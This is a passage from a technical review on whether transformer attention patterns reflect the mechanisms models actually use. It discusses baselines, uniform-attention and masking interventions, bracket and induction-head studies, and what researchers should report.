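which means that changing x slightly changes the predicted distribution of y. The proof assumes that causes act with a delay, that the model sees far enough back, that hidden variables create no false links and that effects don't cancel out exactly. On simulated data, the method matched or beat established ones such as Granger causality, which tests whether one variable's past helps to predict another.

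Wang and colleagues estimated the derivatives by tracing each prediction back through the whole network, so this result is not a success for attention weights. They avoided raw attention because deep layers mix information from many positions. They also tried a cutoff based on the uniform baseline, keeping every link with more than an even share of the total relevance. With longer contexts, this tended to work worse than keeping a fixed number of causes per variable.

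In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) imposed a causal graph on the attention of TabPFN v2, a transformer that makes predictions from small tables. This raised AUROC by 0.011 when the test data differed from the training data. The gain grew as the researchers revealed more of the true graph, and a random graph gave no gain. The model's own attention was therefore probably not making full use of the causal structure.

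### What separates the successes from the failures

Attention is most likely to improve on simpler predictors when the right answer depends on the particular pair and its context. In grammar, for example, Clark and colleagues' parser gained more from BERT's attention than from the distance between words. The same verb has different objects in different sentences, so a fixed list of words can't replace attention. In the perturbation data, many of the same genes respond whichever gene the researchers turn down, so a fixed list of responsive genes already predicts very well and leaves little for attention to add.

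The choice of baseline matters just as much. In RPE1, attention scores 0.09 higher than correlation but 0.12 lower than variance. Variance is the stronger baseline even though it scores single genes and needs no model, although correlation seems the more natural comparison because it scores pairs of genes, as attention does.

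## Does a score far above the baseline show that the model uses the mechanism?

Attention that predicts a relation better than every simpler predictor contains information about that relation, but the model may not use that information to produce its output. Researchers debated this possibility in 2019, and the interventions they tried are still among the main ways to test it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

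Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, with an attention layer on top. According to Won's summary of their finding in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), researchers can alter an attention pattern without changing the prediction. If two very different patterns lead to the same answer, neither convincingly explains why the model gave it.

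Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a researcher had deliberately searched for the altered pattern, so its existence doesn't make the learned pattern meaningless. They also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by replacing the learned weights with uniform ones. If a model does just as well with uniform weights, the task is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. Won describes the reply as refining Jain and Wallace's claim rather than overturning it.

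### Uniform attention as an intervention

The uniform baseline is only a reference score and doesn't change the model, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's test overwrites the attention weights and runs the rest of the model with the new ones.

The two uses can give opposite impressions of the same head. In *red fox saw red*, the last token's attention to *fox* has a lift of about 3. Forcing even attention would replace the head's output with the plain average of the four value vectors. If those vectors were identical, the output would not change, even though the lift would still be about 3.

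Overwriting the attention weights in a trained model tests whether that model depends on its learned pattern. Training a new model with even attention weights from the start instead tests whether the task needs a learned pattern, because the rest of the model can adapt during training.

In *SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) retrained two models that classify recordings of brain activity, using even attention weights in both training and testing. Each model divides a recording into three or seven tokens. Average scores on three datasets changed by between −0.36 and +0.04 points. All six confidence intervals include zero, but the widest runs from −1.15 to +1.23, so a difference of about a point remains possible.

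The learned attention in these models was already almost even, with an entropy above 99.8% of the maximum. This is partly because both models keep their logits between 0 and 1, so no weight can be more than e (about 2.72) times another in the same row. With seven tokens, the largest possible weight is e/(e + 6), or 0.31, which is a lift of 2.2. However, Wang and colleagues found that allowing sharper attention didn't consistently improve the results.

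Forcing a trained model to attend evenly can have a far larger effect. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined transformers that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. In one of them, TabPFNv2, attention in layer 9 is very sharp, with an average largest weight of 0.925. The researchers proposed that the model takes a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by this attention. The probabilities from such a vote correlated at 0.89 with the model's own.

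They then made the attention in layer 9 uniform, and accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the score for always guessing the most common class. This fits the proposed mechanism, because an equal vote among the labelled rows also gives the most common class. But a model that had lost all information about the new row might make the same guess.

TabICLv2, another of these models, has no sharp attention in any layer, and removing any one of its last 12 blocks lowers accuracy by less than 3 points. Forcing attention to be even in all 12 at once lowers it by 29 points, so someone who tested only single blocks would have wrongly concluded that these blocks hardly matter. But the 29-point drop overstates what their attention adds, because a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors before the 12 blocks has an accuracy of 0.812, compared with 0.864 for the whole model and about 0.57 with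 forced even attention. The intervention must have damaged information that was already there, or left it in a form that the final layers could not read.

### Correct models without the expected pattern

A model can also solve a task perfectly while its attention ignores the expected targets. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using strings of balanced brackets of several types. After *( [ ]*, for example, only the round bracket can be closed. A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets and look at the top one. In the corresponding attention pattern, a head attends to the last unmatched open bracket, and earlier researchers had reported heads that do this.

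Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and its depth, meaning how many brackets are open at that point. In the second layer, a token's contribution is its value vector multiplied by e^logit. The usual division by the softmax total drops out, because the next step rescales the sum anyway. They proved that a model can predict optimally at every length only if, for every matched pair,

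contribution of the opening bracket + contribution of the closing bracket = 0

The proof assumes that a pair leaves some remainder, then inserts that pair into the string repeatedly. The remainder grows with each copy until, after rescaling, everything else is negligible. The output then no longer depends on which earlier bracket is still open, although the correct continuation does.

This requirement constrains attention only mildly. The gap between the logits of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Wen and colleagues also proved that this condition is sufficient if the rest of the model is suitable.

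Uniform attention meets the condition because all the gaps are zero. If matching brackets have opposite value vectors, they cancel, and the sum contains only the start token and the brackets that are still open. Each open bracket's vector also carries its depth, so the layers after attention can pick out the deepest one. In *( [ ]*, uniform attention over the start token and three brackets gives the expected target a weight of 0.25, which equals the baseline, yet the prediction is correct. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and the models reached over 99% accuracy.

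Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the stack pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on short strings with two types of bracket. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most second-layer patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied widely across 40 random starting points. The average squared distance between two models' patterns on the same string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Restricting the first layer as in the proof reduced the distance to 0.24 in the one version they measured, so the variety depends heavily on the design.

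The balance condition was a better guide to performance. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, models that violated the condition more did worse. A training penalty that encouraged balance reduced the violations and raised accuracy. The condition follows from a proof about every optimal model of this kind, whereas the stack pattern comes from one familiar algorithm.

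### When training favours even attention

In the bracket task, uniform attention is one solution among many. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found a task in which training produces it, described in *Boule or Baguette?*. Symbols form separate chains, such as A → B → C, and a transformer with one layer and one head has to judge whether one symbol leads to another. One version of the transformer answers as soon as it has read the two symbols. Another first lists the other symbols in the second symbol's chain. After training, both versions had close to uniform attention over 1,000 examples.

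Tong and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain this. Any symbol can appear in any position, equally often with the answer "yes" and the answer "no". Extra attention to one position might make the model more confident about one example, but would make the model less confident about another with the opposite answer. Training tends to maximise the smallest margin of confidence, so it should not favour any position.

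The layer after attention sorts the symbols by chain. Many of its units respond with the same sign to every symbol in a chain, so the responses to two symbols from the same chain reinforce each other, while the responses to two from different chains often cancel.

A score relative to uniform attention can't be high for this solution. The version that answers immediately can attend to only two tokens, and both are targets, so the attention mass on the targets and the baseline are both 1. The lift is therefore 1 even if the head puts no weight on one of the symbols. For the version that lists a chain, a researcher might expect the head to attend more to a second copy of the first symbol. The trained head would again have a lift of about 1, and a head with the expected preference would score higher, even though training doesn't favour that preference.

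If a mechanism predicts even attention, researchers can measure the distance between a head's attention weights and an even split. Tong and colleagues did this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. But this score needs a different baseline, because attention in an untrained transformer is also often close to even.

A perfect match still would not show how well the model had learned the task. As Tong and colleagues added more chains, the version that answers immediately became much less accurate on pairs further apart than those in training. But the version that lists the chain stayed accurate, with the same evenly spread attention.

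### Blocking only the induction pattern

Switching off a whole head removes everything it does. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) also tried a narrower intervention. They set the mask to minus infinity only for the positions that an induction head should attend to, so the head keeps working but can't attend to those positions.

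They selected heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B with a repeated-token test. The best head in Llama scored 0.98, which is too high for a plain average over all target weights, so their code must sum the targets' weights or count only one earlier copy. The models then had to learn a pattern from labelled examples. One task was to tell whether four letters repeat in the form *X H X H*, and another was to tell fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt and interventions on 3% of the heads. Random guessing would score 50%.

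| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads off | Only the pattern blocked | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

In Llama, blocking the pattern does 82% as much damage as switching the heads off on the letter task, and 57% as much on the word pairs. This ties the loss to particular attention weights, which switching off whole heads can't do. The random heads came from the same layers, so differences between layers can't explain the gap.

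In InternLM2, blocking the pattern does more damage than switching the heads off. This is probably because softmax moves the targets' share of attention to other positions when the mask removes them, so the head passes on the wrong content. Crosbie and Shutova switched heads off by substituting their average output, which may be less disruptive. They did not run a control that blocks other positions in the same heads that receive just as much attention, so some of the damage could come from disturbing the heads rather than from losing the induction targets. They also tested ordinary language tasks, but there they only switched heads off, so the evidence about the pattern itself comes from the artificial tasks.

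### A pattern that predicts a rule without causing it

Attention patterns can help predict a model's behavior even if they don't cause it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could learn either rule. New strings such as *))((* have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, so whether a model accepts them shows which rule it follows.

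Li and colleagues looked for heads that detect violations, the positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far. A head qualified if, in at least 80% of the strings containing both violations and other positions, it gave every violation more attention than every other position, or the reverse. This means an AUROC of exactly 1 or 0. In a string of 20 brackets with 5 violations, a random ordering would meet this condition about once in 7,750 tries.

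Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on the new ones. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head. A simpler predictor used the number of layers, the number of heads and one training setting (weight decay). Its AUROC for whether held-out models followed the rule was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. For combinations of layers and weight decay not used to fit the predictor, its AUROC fell to 0.54, while the AUROC for the attention heads fell to 0.73.

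Li and colleagues then made every head attend evenly to all positions. As expected, models whose heads had attended to violations became worse at applying the nesting rule. Other models had heads that attend to violations only if the last position is a violation. On the new strings, which always end level, these heads attend to the positions that are not violations. These models became better at applying the rule when their attention was made even, so their learned attention had been hindering them from applying the rule, even though it predicted that they would apply it.

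This reversal appears only when Li and colleagues classify the heads by their attention on the new strings. When they classified the heads on the familiar strings, as was done for the prediction, forcing their attention to be even tended to reduce accuracy for both types. About a quarter of the heads that switch targets had changed their behavior between the two sets. So the heads used for the successful prediction were mostly not the ones that suppressed the rule.

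The intervention also had little effect on familiar strings, lowering accuracy by an average of 0.6%. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that the models didn't need their attention patterns.

In a second experiment, 79 language models turned statements into questions. To do this correctly, a model has to move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, as in *Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?* Models with a head that attended to this verb were more likely to choose it in new kinds of sentence. But forcing those heads to attend evenly changed accuracy by only −0.7 points (confidence interval −2.0 to +0.4), so there was no sign that the behavior depended on the attention pattern.

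### Attention that tracks importance in only one task

The same attention layer can reflect causal importance in one task and not in another. Won's model detects fake voices, which are either synthetic speech or recordings played back to fool a system. It attends to 13 layers of a separate speech model instead of to words. Won removed one of these layers at a time from the attention and measured how much the error rate rose.

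For played-back recordings, layers with more attention tended to cause more damage when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35). This contrast is only suggestive, because the results come from 13 layers in one trained model and a Bonferroni correction for two tests would raise the smaller p-value to 0.06.

A second intervention makes it more believable. The attention weights combine the speech model's output with hand-designed acoustic features. Switching off this whole branch raised the error rate for played-back recordings from 2.00% to 2.76% but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. In the synthetic task, the branch made little useful contribution for attention to track. The attention pattern was still almost the same each time Won resampled the data (average correlation 0.99), so a stable pattern is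 not evidence that the model relies on it.

### Models whose mechanism researchers know

Researchers can check a score against the right answer in transformers with a built-in mechanism, such as those from Tracr and InterpBench. They can score every head, then count how many important heads the score identifies and how many idle heads it wrongly selects. They can check an intervention the same way. The result may not carry over to ordinary trained models, which can solve the same task in different ways, as the bracket experiments showed.

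Another approach is to build a solution by hand and compare it with trained models. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, used sequences in which each token depends on the token a fixed number of steps back. This lag differs between sequences, so the model has to work it out from the context. Their hand-built transformer does this in three layers:

- The first layer attends to the tokens at each possible lag, in proportion to how likely each one makes the current token.
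- The second layer collects this evidence from the whole sequence. With three consecutive lags, it has three heads, and each attends evenly to every third token.
- The third layer adds up the evidence for each lag and attends to the token at the best-supported one, which the model uses to predict the next token.

Trained three-layer models predicted as well as the hand-built one, and two-layer models without feed-forward parts could not solve the task. D'Angelo and colleagues measured this match in predictions, and they support the match in attention with pictures of the patterns, which appear to have the same structure. This is good evidence that training finds something similar, but pictures have no chance level, and we can't use them to rank a close match above a rough one.

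A score for this match would need a separate baseline in each layer. In a 128-token sequence with lags of 1, 2 and 3, a perfect second-layer head spreads the last token's attention evenly over 42 positions, about 0.024 each, for a lift of only 3. A perfect third-layer head puts all its attention on one position, for a lift of 128. A single threshold for both layers would either reject correct second-layer heads or accept very weak third-layer ones.

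The heads in the second layer can also swap roles without changing the result, so researchers would have to match the model's heads to the construction's heads before comparing patterns. D'Angelo and colleagues describe other constructions, including one for two lags that needs fewer heads. A poor match with one construction therefore would not show that the model uses a meaningfully different algorithm.

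### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim | Agreement score | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The head attends where the mechanism predicts | Above the uniform, positional and simpler baselines on new data | Not needed |
| The model depends on the head | Not needed | Switching it off does more damage than switching off random heads in the same layer |
| The model depends on the head's attention to the targets | Above the same baselines | Blocking the targets does more damage than blocking other positions with equal attention |
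| The task needs learned attention | Not needed | Models trained with uniform attention do worse |
| The pattern predicts what a model will do | Related to behavior in models left out of the analysis, beyond what their settings predict | Not needed |
| The model follows the whole algorithm | A match at every step | Changing the information at each step changes the output as the algorithm predicts |

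If a head scores high but the intervention has no effect, other heads may be compensating, the pattern may be a by-product, or the model may need the head only on data the researchers didn't test. Switching off groups of heads and testing on unfamiliar inputs can help distinguish these explanations.

If the score is low but the intervention greatly reduces performance, the head matters and the researchers probably chose the wrong targets. But the right targets can also score low, as the predicted video frames do in the robot-control model EWAM.

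## What do researchers report, and what does a reader need to know?

Readers can judge an agreement score only if researchers publish enough detail to check it, and no agreed standard specifies what to publish. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the study of how networks compute their outputs still has no standard system for auditing experiments. Several groups proposed rules in 2025 and 2026, but none of the rules deals specifically with attention scores.

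### Proposed checklists

Lan and colleagues recommend four general checks: testing an explanation on held-out and altered inputs, using random or complete samples and reporting the failures, confirming that the result gets worse on null models, and intervening on the model. They offer these as high-level examples, expect more detailed guidelines to follow, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

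The workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also requires researchers to report all explanations that fit the evidence equally well, which is less common. If an attention head matches adjectives to nouns no better than the rule "always pick the previous token" does, they would report both adjective-noun matching and previous-token attention as possible explanations.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers who make causal claims to say in the abstract that the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. In an audit of ten papers, they found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed some of them. They also report finding no such section in another audit of 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and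 publication details, so that audit can't establish what the full papers contain.

The proposal closest to a rule for attention scores comes from research on DNA. Models in this field predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and attribution methods estimate how much each DNA letter contributed to the prediction. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, measured how far the highest-scoring stretch overlapped with the known binding site. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, worked out the chance value of this score. For a site of L letters in a window of N letters, a randomly placed stretch of the same length overlaps on average with this share of the site:

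L / (N − L + 1)

In 512-letter windows, the overlap score expected by chance is 0.012 for a 6-letter site and 0.043 for a 21-letter one. Han and Kim therefore want researchers to report every overlap score with its chance value and a value corrected by rescaling. They also ask researchers to report the model's prediction on a fully masked input, test whether the task requires the order of the letters at all, and state the unit of deletion when comparing models that split DNA differently.

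Han and Kim's results support a narrower conclusion than their claim that correcting for chance overturns Zhou and colleagues' classification of five proteins. For GATA1, which Zhou and colleagues had chosen as a hard case, the correction lowers the score only from 0.502 to 0.479, and GATA1 ranks second of the five with or without it. The correction matters for SP1 and TBP, whose raw scores of 0.009 and 0.013 could be mistaken for weak successes but are below the chance value of about 0.05. Han and Kim describe the same five scores in one place as measurements on their own models and in another as values read from Zhou and colleagues' plot, so a checklist should include the source of each number.

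Benchmarks are another way to set a standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing methods on models with known mechanisms, such as those compiled from programs. These tests would validate a scoring method in general, but researchers would still have to report the baseline for each new use.

### Axioms for a whole algorithm

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed a stricter test for claims that a model follows an entire algorithm. The researcher divides the model into steps and writes a readable program with the same number of steps. One function translates the model's internal vectors into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back into vectors. Four axioms then require each kind of error to occur on no more than a share ε of inputs:

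- **Component equivalence:** starting from the model's own state, each step of the program gives the same result as the model's step.
- **Prefix equivalence:** the program, run from the beginning, reaches the same state as the model after every step.
- **Component replaceability:** swapping one of the model's steps for the program's version leaves the final answer unchanged.
- **Prefix replaceability:** swapping all the steps up to any point leaves the final answer unchanged.

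The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can add up. If each of ten steps differs from the model on 5% of inputs, the whole program could differ on as many as 50%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Each formula has ten clauses, each containing two variables or their negations. In the first layer, the second variable in a clause attends mainly to itself and the first variable, which suggested that this layer reads the formula clause by clause. The program's clauses matched the model's on every test formula. Palumbo and colleagues report ε as 0.0000374 instead of zero because they give the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 3/n after n tests without an error. Replacing the first layer with the program's version changed about 4% of the model's answers.

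Attention did not explain the second layer, so Palumbo and colleagues studied 34 of its feed-forward neurons and wrote two programs to describe them. The simpler program failed to match the neurons on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the more complex one. But replacing the model's steps with the simpler program changed 0.3% of its answers, compared with 1.3% for the complex one. A researcher who checked only agreement with the neurons would have preferred the complex program, even though the simpler one better preserved the model's answers.

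Error rates measured under the axioms also need a chance value for comparison, although the axioms don't require one. Half of the test formulas have no solution, and the 34 neurons should nearly always stay off for these. A program that always predicted "all off" would therefore match on roughly half of the formulas, so the right comparison for an error of 18% is an error of about 50%, not 100%.

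### A score of 5.40 on a scale that ends at 1

Diederich (2025), in *AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, trained small transformers with a penalty that pushes attention into blocks of five neighbouring tokens. The penalty ranges from zero in the "distributed" model to full strength in the "localist" one. Diederich defines "pointer fidelity" as the average attention on the positions that a rule specifies. This average can't exceed 1, but Diederich reports 5.40 for the localist model and 1.07 for the distributed one.

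Diederich explains that the reported score multiplies the attention on each target by an importance weight. A score of 5.40 must add up several queries, because no importance weight exceeds 1 and the attention weights from one query sum to 1, so the weighted total for one query can't exceed 1. The formula in the results section does include a sum over queries. Diederich also says that the importance weights can add up to more than 1 across blocks, but this can't fully explain the score.

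Diederich describes the distributed model's score of 1.07 as approaching the uniform baseline but doesn't derive that baseline. The baseline is 1 if every query can attend to all N positions and has its targets in its own block. The importance weights within a block sum to 1, so uniform attention gives each query a score of 1/N, and the scores of N queries add up to 1. The distributed model would then be at 1.07 times chance and the localist model at 5.4 times chance.

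With a causal mask, the baseline for 200 tokens would be about 3.1 if importance were spread evenly over each block, which would put the distributed model far below chance. But the entropy values suggest there was no mask. The distributed model's average entropy is 7.18 bits, which requires at least 145 visible positions. The paper mentions sequences of 64 tokens, for which the maximum is 6 bits, and samples of 200 tokens, for which uniform attention with a causal mask would average only 6.2 bits. So either each query could attend to most of the 200 tokens, including later ones, or the context was longer than the paper indicates. A missing mask would give the model access to the word it has to predict, which might also explain why such a small model predicts the next word correctly 84% of the time.

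If 5.40 is a sum over 200 queries, the weighted average is 0.027 per query. With three to five equally important targets in each block, the localist model would put between 0.08 and 0.14 of its attention on them, compared with 0.015 to 0.025 at chance. That is a clear preference, but far from the near-perfect fidelity that the paper's theory describes. To replace this estimate with a comparable number, a reader would need:

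- the number of queries in the sum
- the number of positions each query could see
- the targets and importance weights for each query
- the way the score combines heads and layers.

Even with these facts, a deeper problem would remain, because Diederich used the models' own attention to choose the targets and set their importance. Suppose four targets share 0.10 of a query's attention equally. Each has an importance weight of 0.25, so the weighted score is 0.025. If one target receives all 0.10 instead, its weight rises to 1 and the score rises to 0.10, although total attention on the targets hasn't changed. The score therefore partly measures how concentrated attention is, whether or not it follows a rule. The blocks are also runs of neighbouring tokens, so a head that just attends to nearby tokens would score well.

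### Combining heads and layers

Researchers who want one attention score for a whole model have to combine hundreds of patterns. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, did this in three ways for the attention from the last token of a prompt to each earlier sentence:

- **Mean:** average the weights over all heads and layers.
- **Maximum:** take the largest weight from any head in any layer.
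- **Rollout:** average the heads in each layer, mix the result half and half with each position's attention to itself, and multiply the layers together. The mixing represents information that bypasses attention.

The squared correlation between the mean and maximum scores ranged from 0.670 to 0.957 across models. The squared correlation between rollout and either of these scores was at most 0.054. Researchers could therefore reach a different conclusion about which sentences a model attends to just by switching to rollout.

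The three methods also have different chance values. Suppose that each of 144 heads puts all its attention on one random position out of 100. A position's mean score across heads is then 0.01 on average. Its maximum score is 1 if at least one head picked it and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.76. The mean, however, can stay near chance even when one head attends only to the target. If the other 143 heads attend evenly to all positions, the target's mean score is 0.017.

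Rollout is even further from the usual uniform baseline. In a causal model, each layer can move weight to earlier positions but not to later ones, so weight accumulates at the start. If every head in a 32-layer model spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens, rollout from the last token would give the first token over 99% of the weight. (Each layer reduces the average distance to the first token by a quarter, and 99 × 0.75³² is about 0.01.) This drift may be one reason rollout has so little in common with the other two scores.

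Chlenski and colleagues also found that all three scores were similar across models, with median squared correlations between 0.86 and 0.90. However, they added up the attention on each sentence's tokens, so long sentences would score highly in every model even if attention were spread evenly across tokens. The scores barely predicted how much an answer changed when the researchers deleted a sentence, with median squared correlations of 0.005 or less.

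### What nine studies report

This table compares nine studies chosen for their different scores, so it doesn't show how common each practice is in the field. A dash marks an item that the comparison doesn't determine.

| Study | Score | Length | Compared with | Left out | Heads searched | Uncertainty | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Precision above 0.3 | Up to 512 amino acids | Background frequency, shuffled rows | Special tokens | 144 to 768 | z-test with Bonferroni correction | None |
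| Wu and colleagues | Share of needle copied | 1,000 to 50,000 tokens | Fixed cutoff of 0.1 | – | All | – | Heads off, with random heads as control |
| Bayram | Top position in needle | 1,024 to 8,192 tokens | Fixed cutoff of 0.1 | – | All | Three seeds | Heads off, with random heads as control |
| Pouw and colleagues | Weight on target | 200 tokens, plus real prompts | Random earlier token | – | 1,024 | – | Heads off, with random heads as control |
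| Oskin | Lift at matched distance | 2,048 tokens | Average at the same distance | Sinks | All | – | – |
| Kendiukhov | AUROC | 2,000 genes | Gene-level features, correlation | The perturbed gene | 324 | Bootstrap, correction for 153 tests | Heads off, attention made even |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Exact match at each step | 41 tokens | No baseline in the axioms | All but clause ends and last token | 5 | Upper confidence limit | Steps replaced by program |
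| Chlenski and colleagues | Squared correlation | About 8 segments per prompt | Shuffled deletion effects | – | All, combined | Bootstrap by prompt | Segments deleted from input |
| Diederich | Weighted fidelity | 64 or 200 tokens | Uniform baseline, not derived | – | 3, averaged | Spread over three parts of the corpus | Penalty varied in training |

Vig, Pouw, Oskin and Kendiukhov all compare the attention score with a measured baseline. Wu and Bayram instead use a fixed cutoff, which is further above chance in longer texts.

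Kendiukhov's row is the fullest, but a reader still needs one more detail to interpret the intervention. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's heads by how well they recovered known regulatory links. Switching off the top 50 barely lowered the AUROC for predicting which genes respond, from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the top-ranked heads matter less than random ones.

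The conclusion depends on which layer the score was measured in. The starting value of 0.704 matches the score for attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov measured the effect there, switching off heads in later layers could not have changed the score, which would explain why switching off all of layer 14 did not change it at all. The heads that recover known links are concentrated in late layers, whereas random heads can come from any layer, so more of the random heads could have affected layer 13. The comparison may therefore reflect the heads' position rather than their importance.

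### A minimal report

Readers need to know which baseline was used as much as they need its value. *Null importance* (2026) observes that recent disputes over how to evaluate gene perturbation models are largely about which null to use.

A single estimate can also look more stable than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that such estimates can create unjustified confidence in an explanation. In Han and Kim's experiments, GATA1's corrected score was about 0.49 in three training runs but 0.32 and 0.27 in two others, even though the models predicted binding almost equally well.

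Researchers also need to report how often the match fails. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract details from 3,575 genomics papers and found that most reported only one to three successful examples.

Each item below would have prevented or exposed a specific problem:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The target positions, and the formula for combining several targets | A perfect induction head can score 0.50 or 1 on the same test |
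| The number of queries, targets and visible positions, by length bin | The same preference can give a weight of 0.94 in a short text and 0.015 in a long one |
| The excluded positions and the share of attention they held | A head with 1% of its attention on the target can score 1.0 once the sink is gone |
| The scores of even attention and the best simple rule on the same queries | A head can score six times the background frequency and still do no better than "previous token" |
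| The method for combining heads and layers | Rollout can disagree almost completely with the mean |
| The number of heads, layers, cutoffs and scores tried, and the data used to choose among them | The best of 144 useless heads can score 18% when chance is 10% |
| An interval based on independent texts or proteins, and repeated training runs if the claim covers more than one trained model | Neighbouring pairs are not independent evidence, and one run may be unusual |
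| Results for the whole sample, including failures | A few good examples don't show how often the match occurs |
| Whether the claim is about agreement or use and, for use, the intervention, its control and the layer where the effect was measured | An intervention can't affect a score taken from an earlier layer |

One sentence can hold most of this. All the numbers in this example are invented:

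> One head was chosen from 144 using 100 articles, then tested on 400 others. It put 0.31 of its attention from direct objects on their verbs (95% interval 0.29 to 0.33, resampling articles). The test covered 6,200 objects, each with one target and 64 to 127 visible tokens. Even attention would put 0.011 on the target, and non-targets at the same distances received 0.12, excluding the first token, which held 0.42 of the weight. Switching off the head lowered the model's accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

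A reader can work out from this sentence that the head's lift is 28 over even attention but only 2.6 at matched distances. Before the exclusion, the verbs received about 0.18 of the head's attention. The head's attention matches the grammar more closely than distance explains, but the intervention provides no evidence that the model depends on this head more than on others in that layer.
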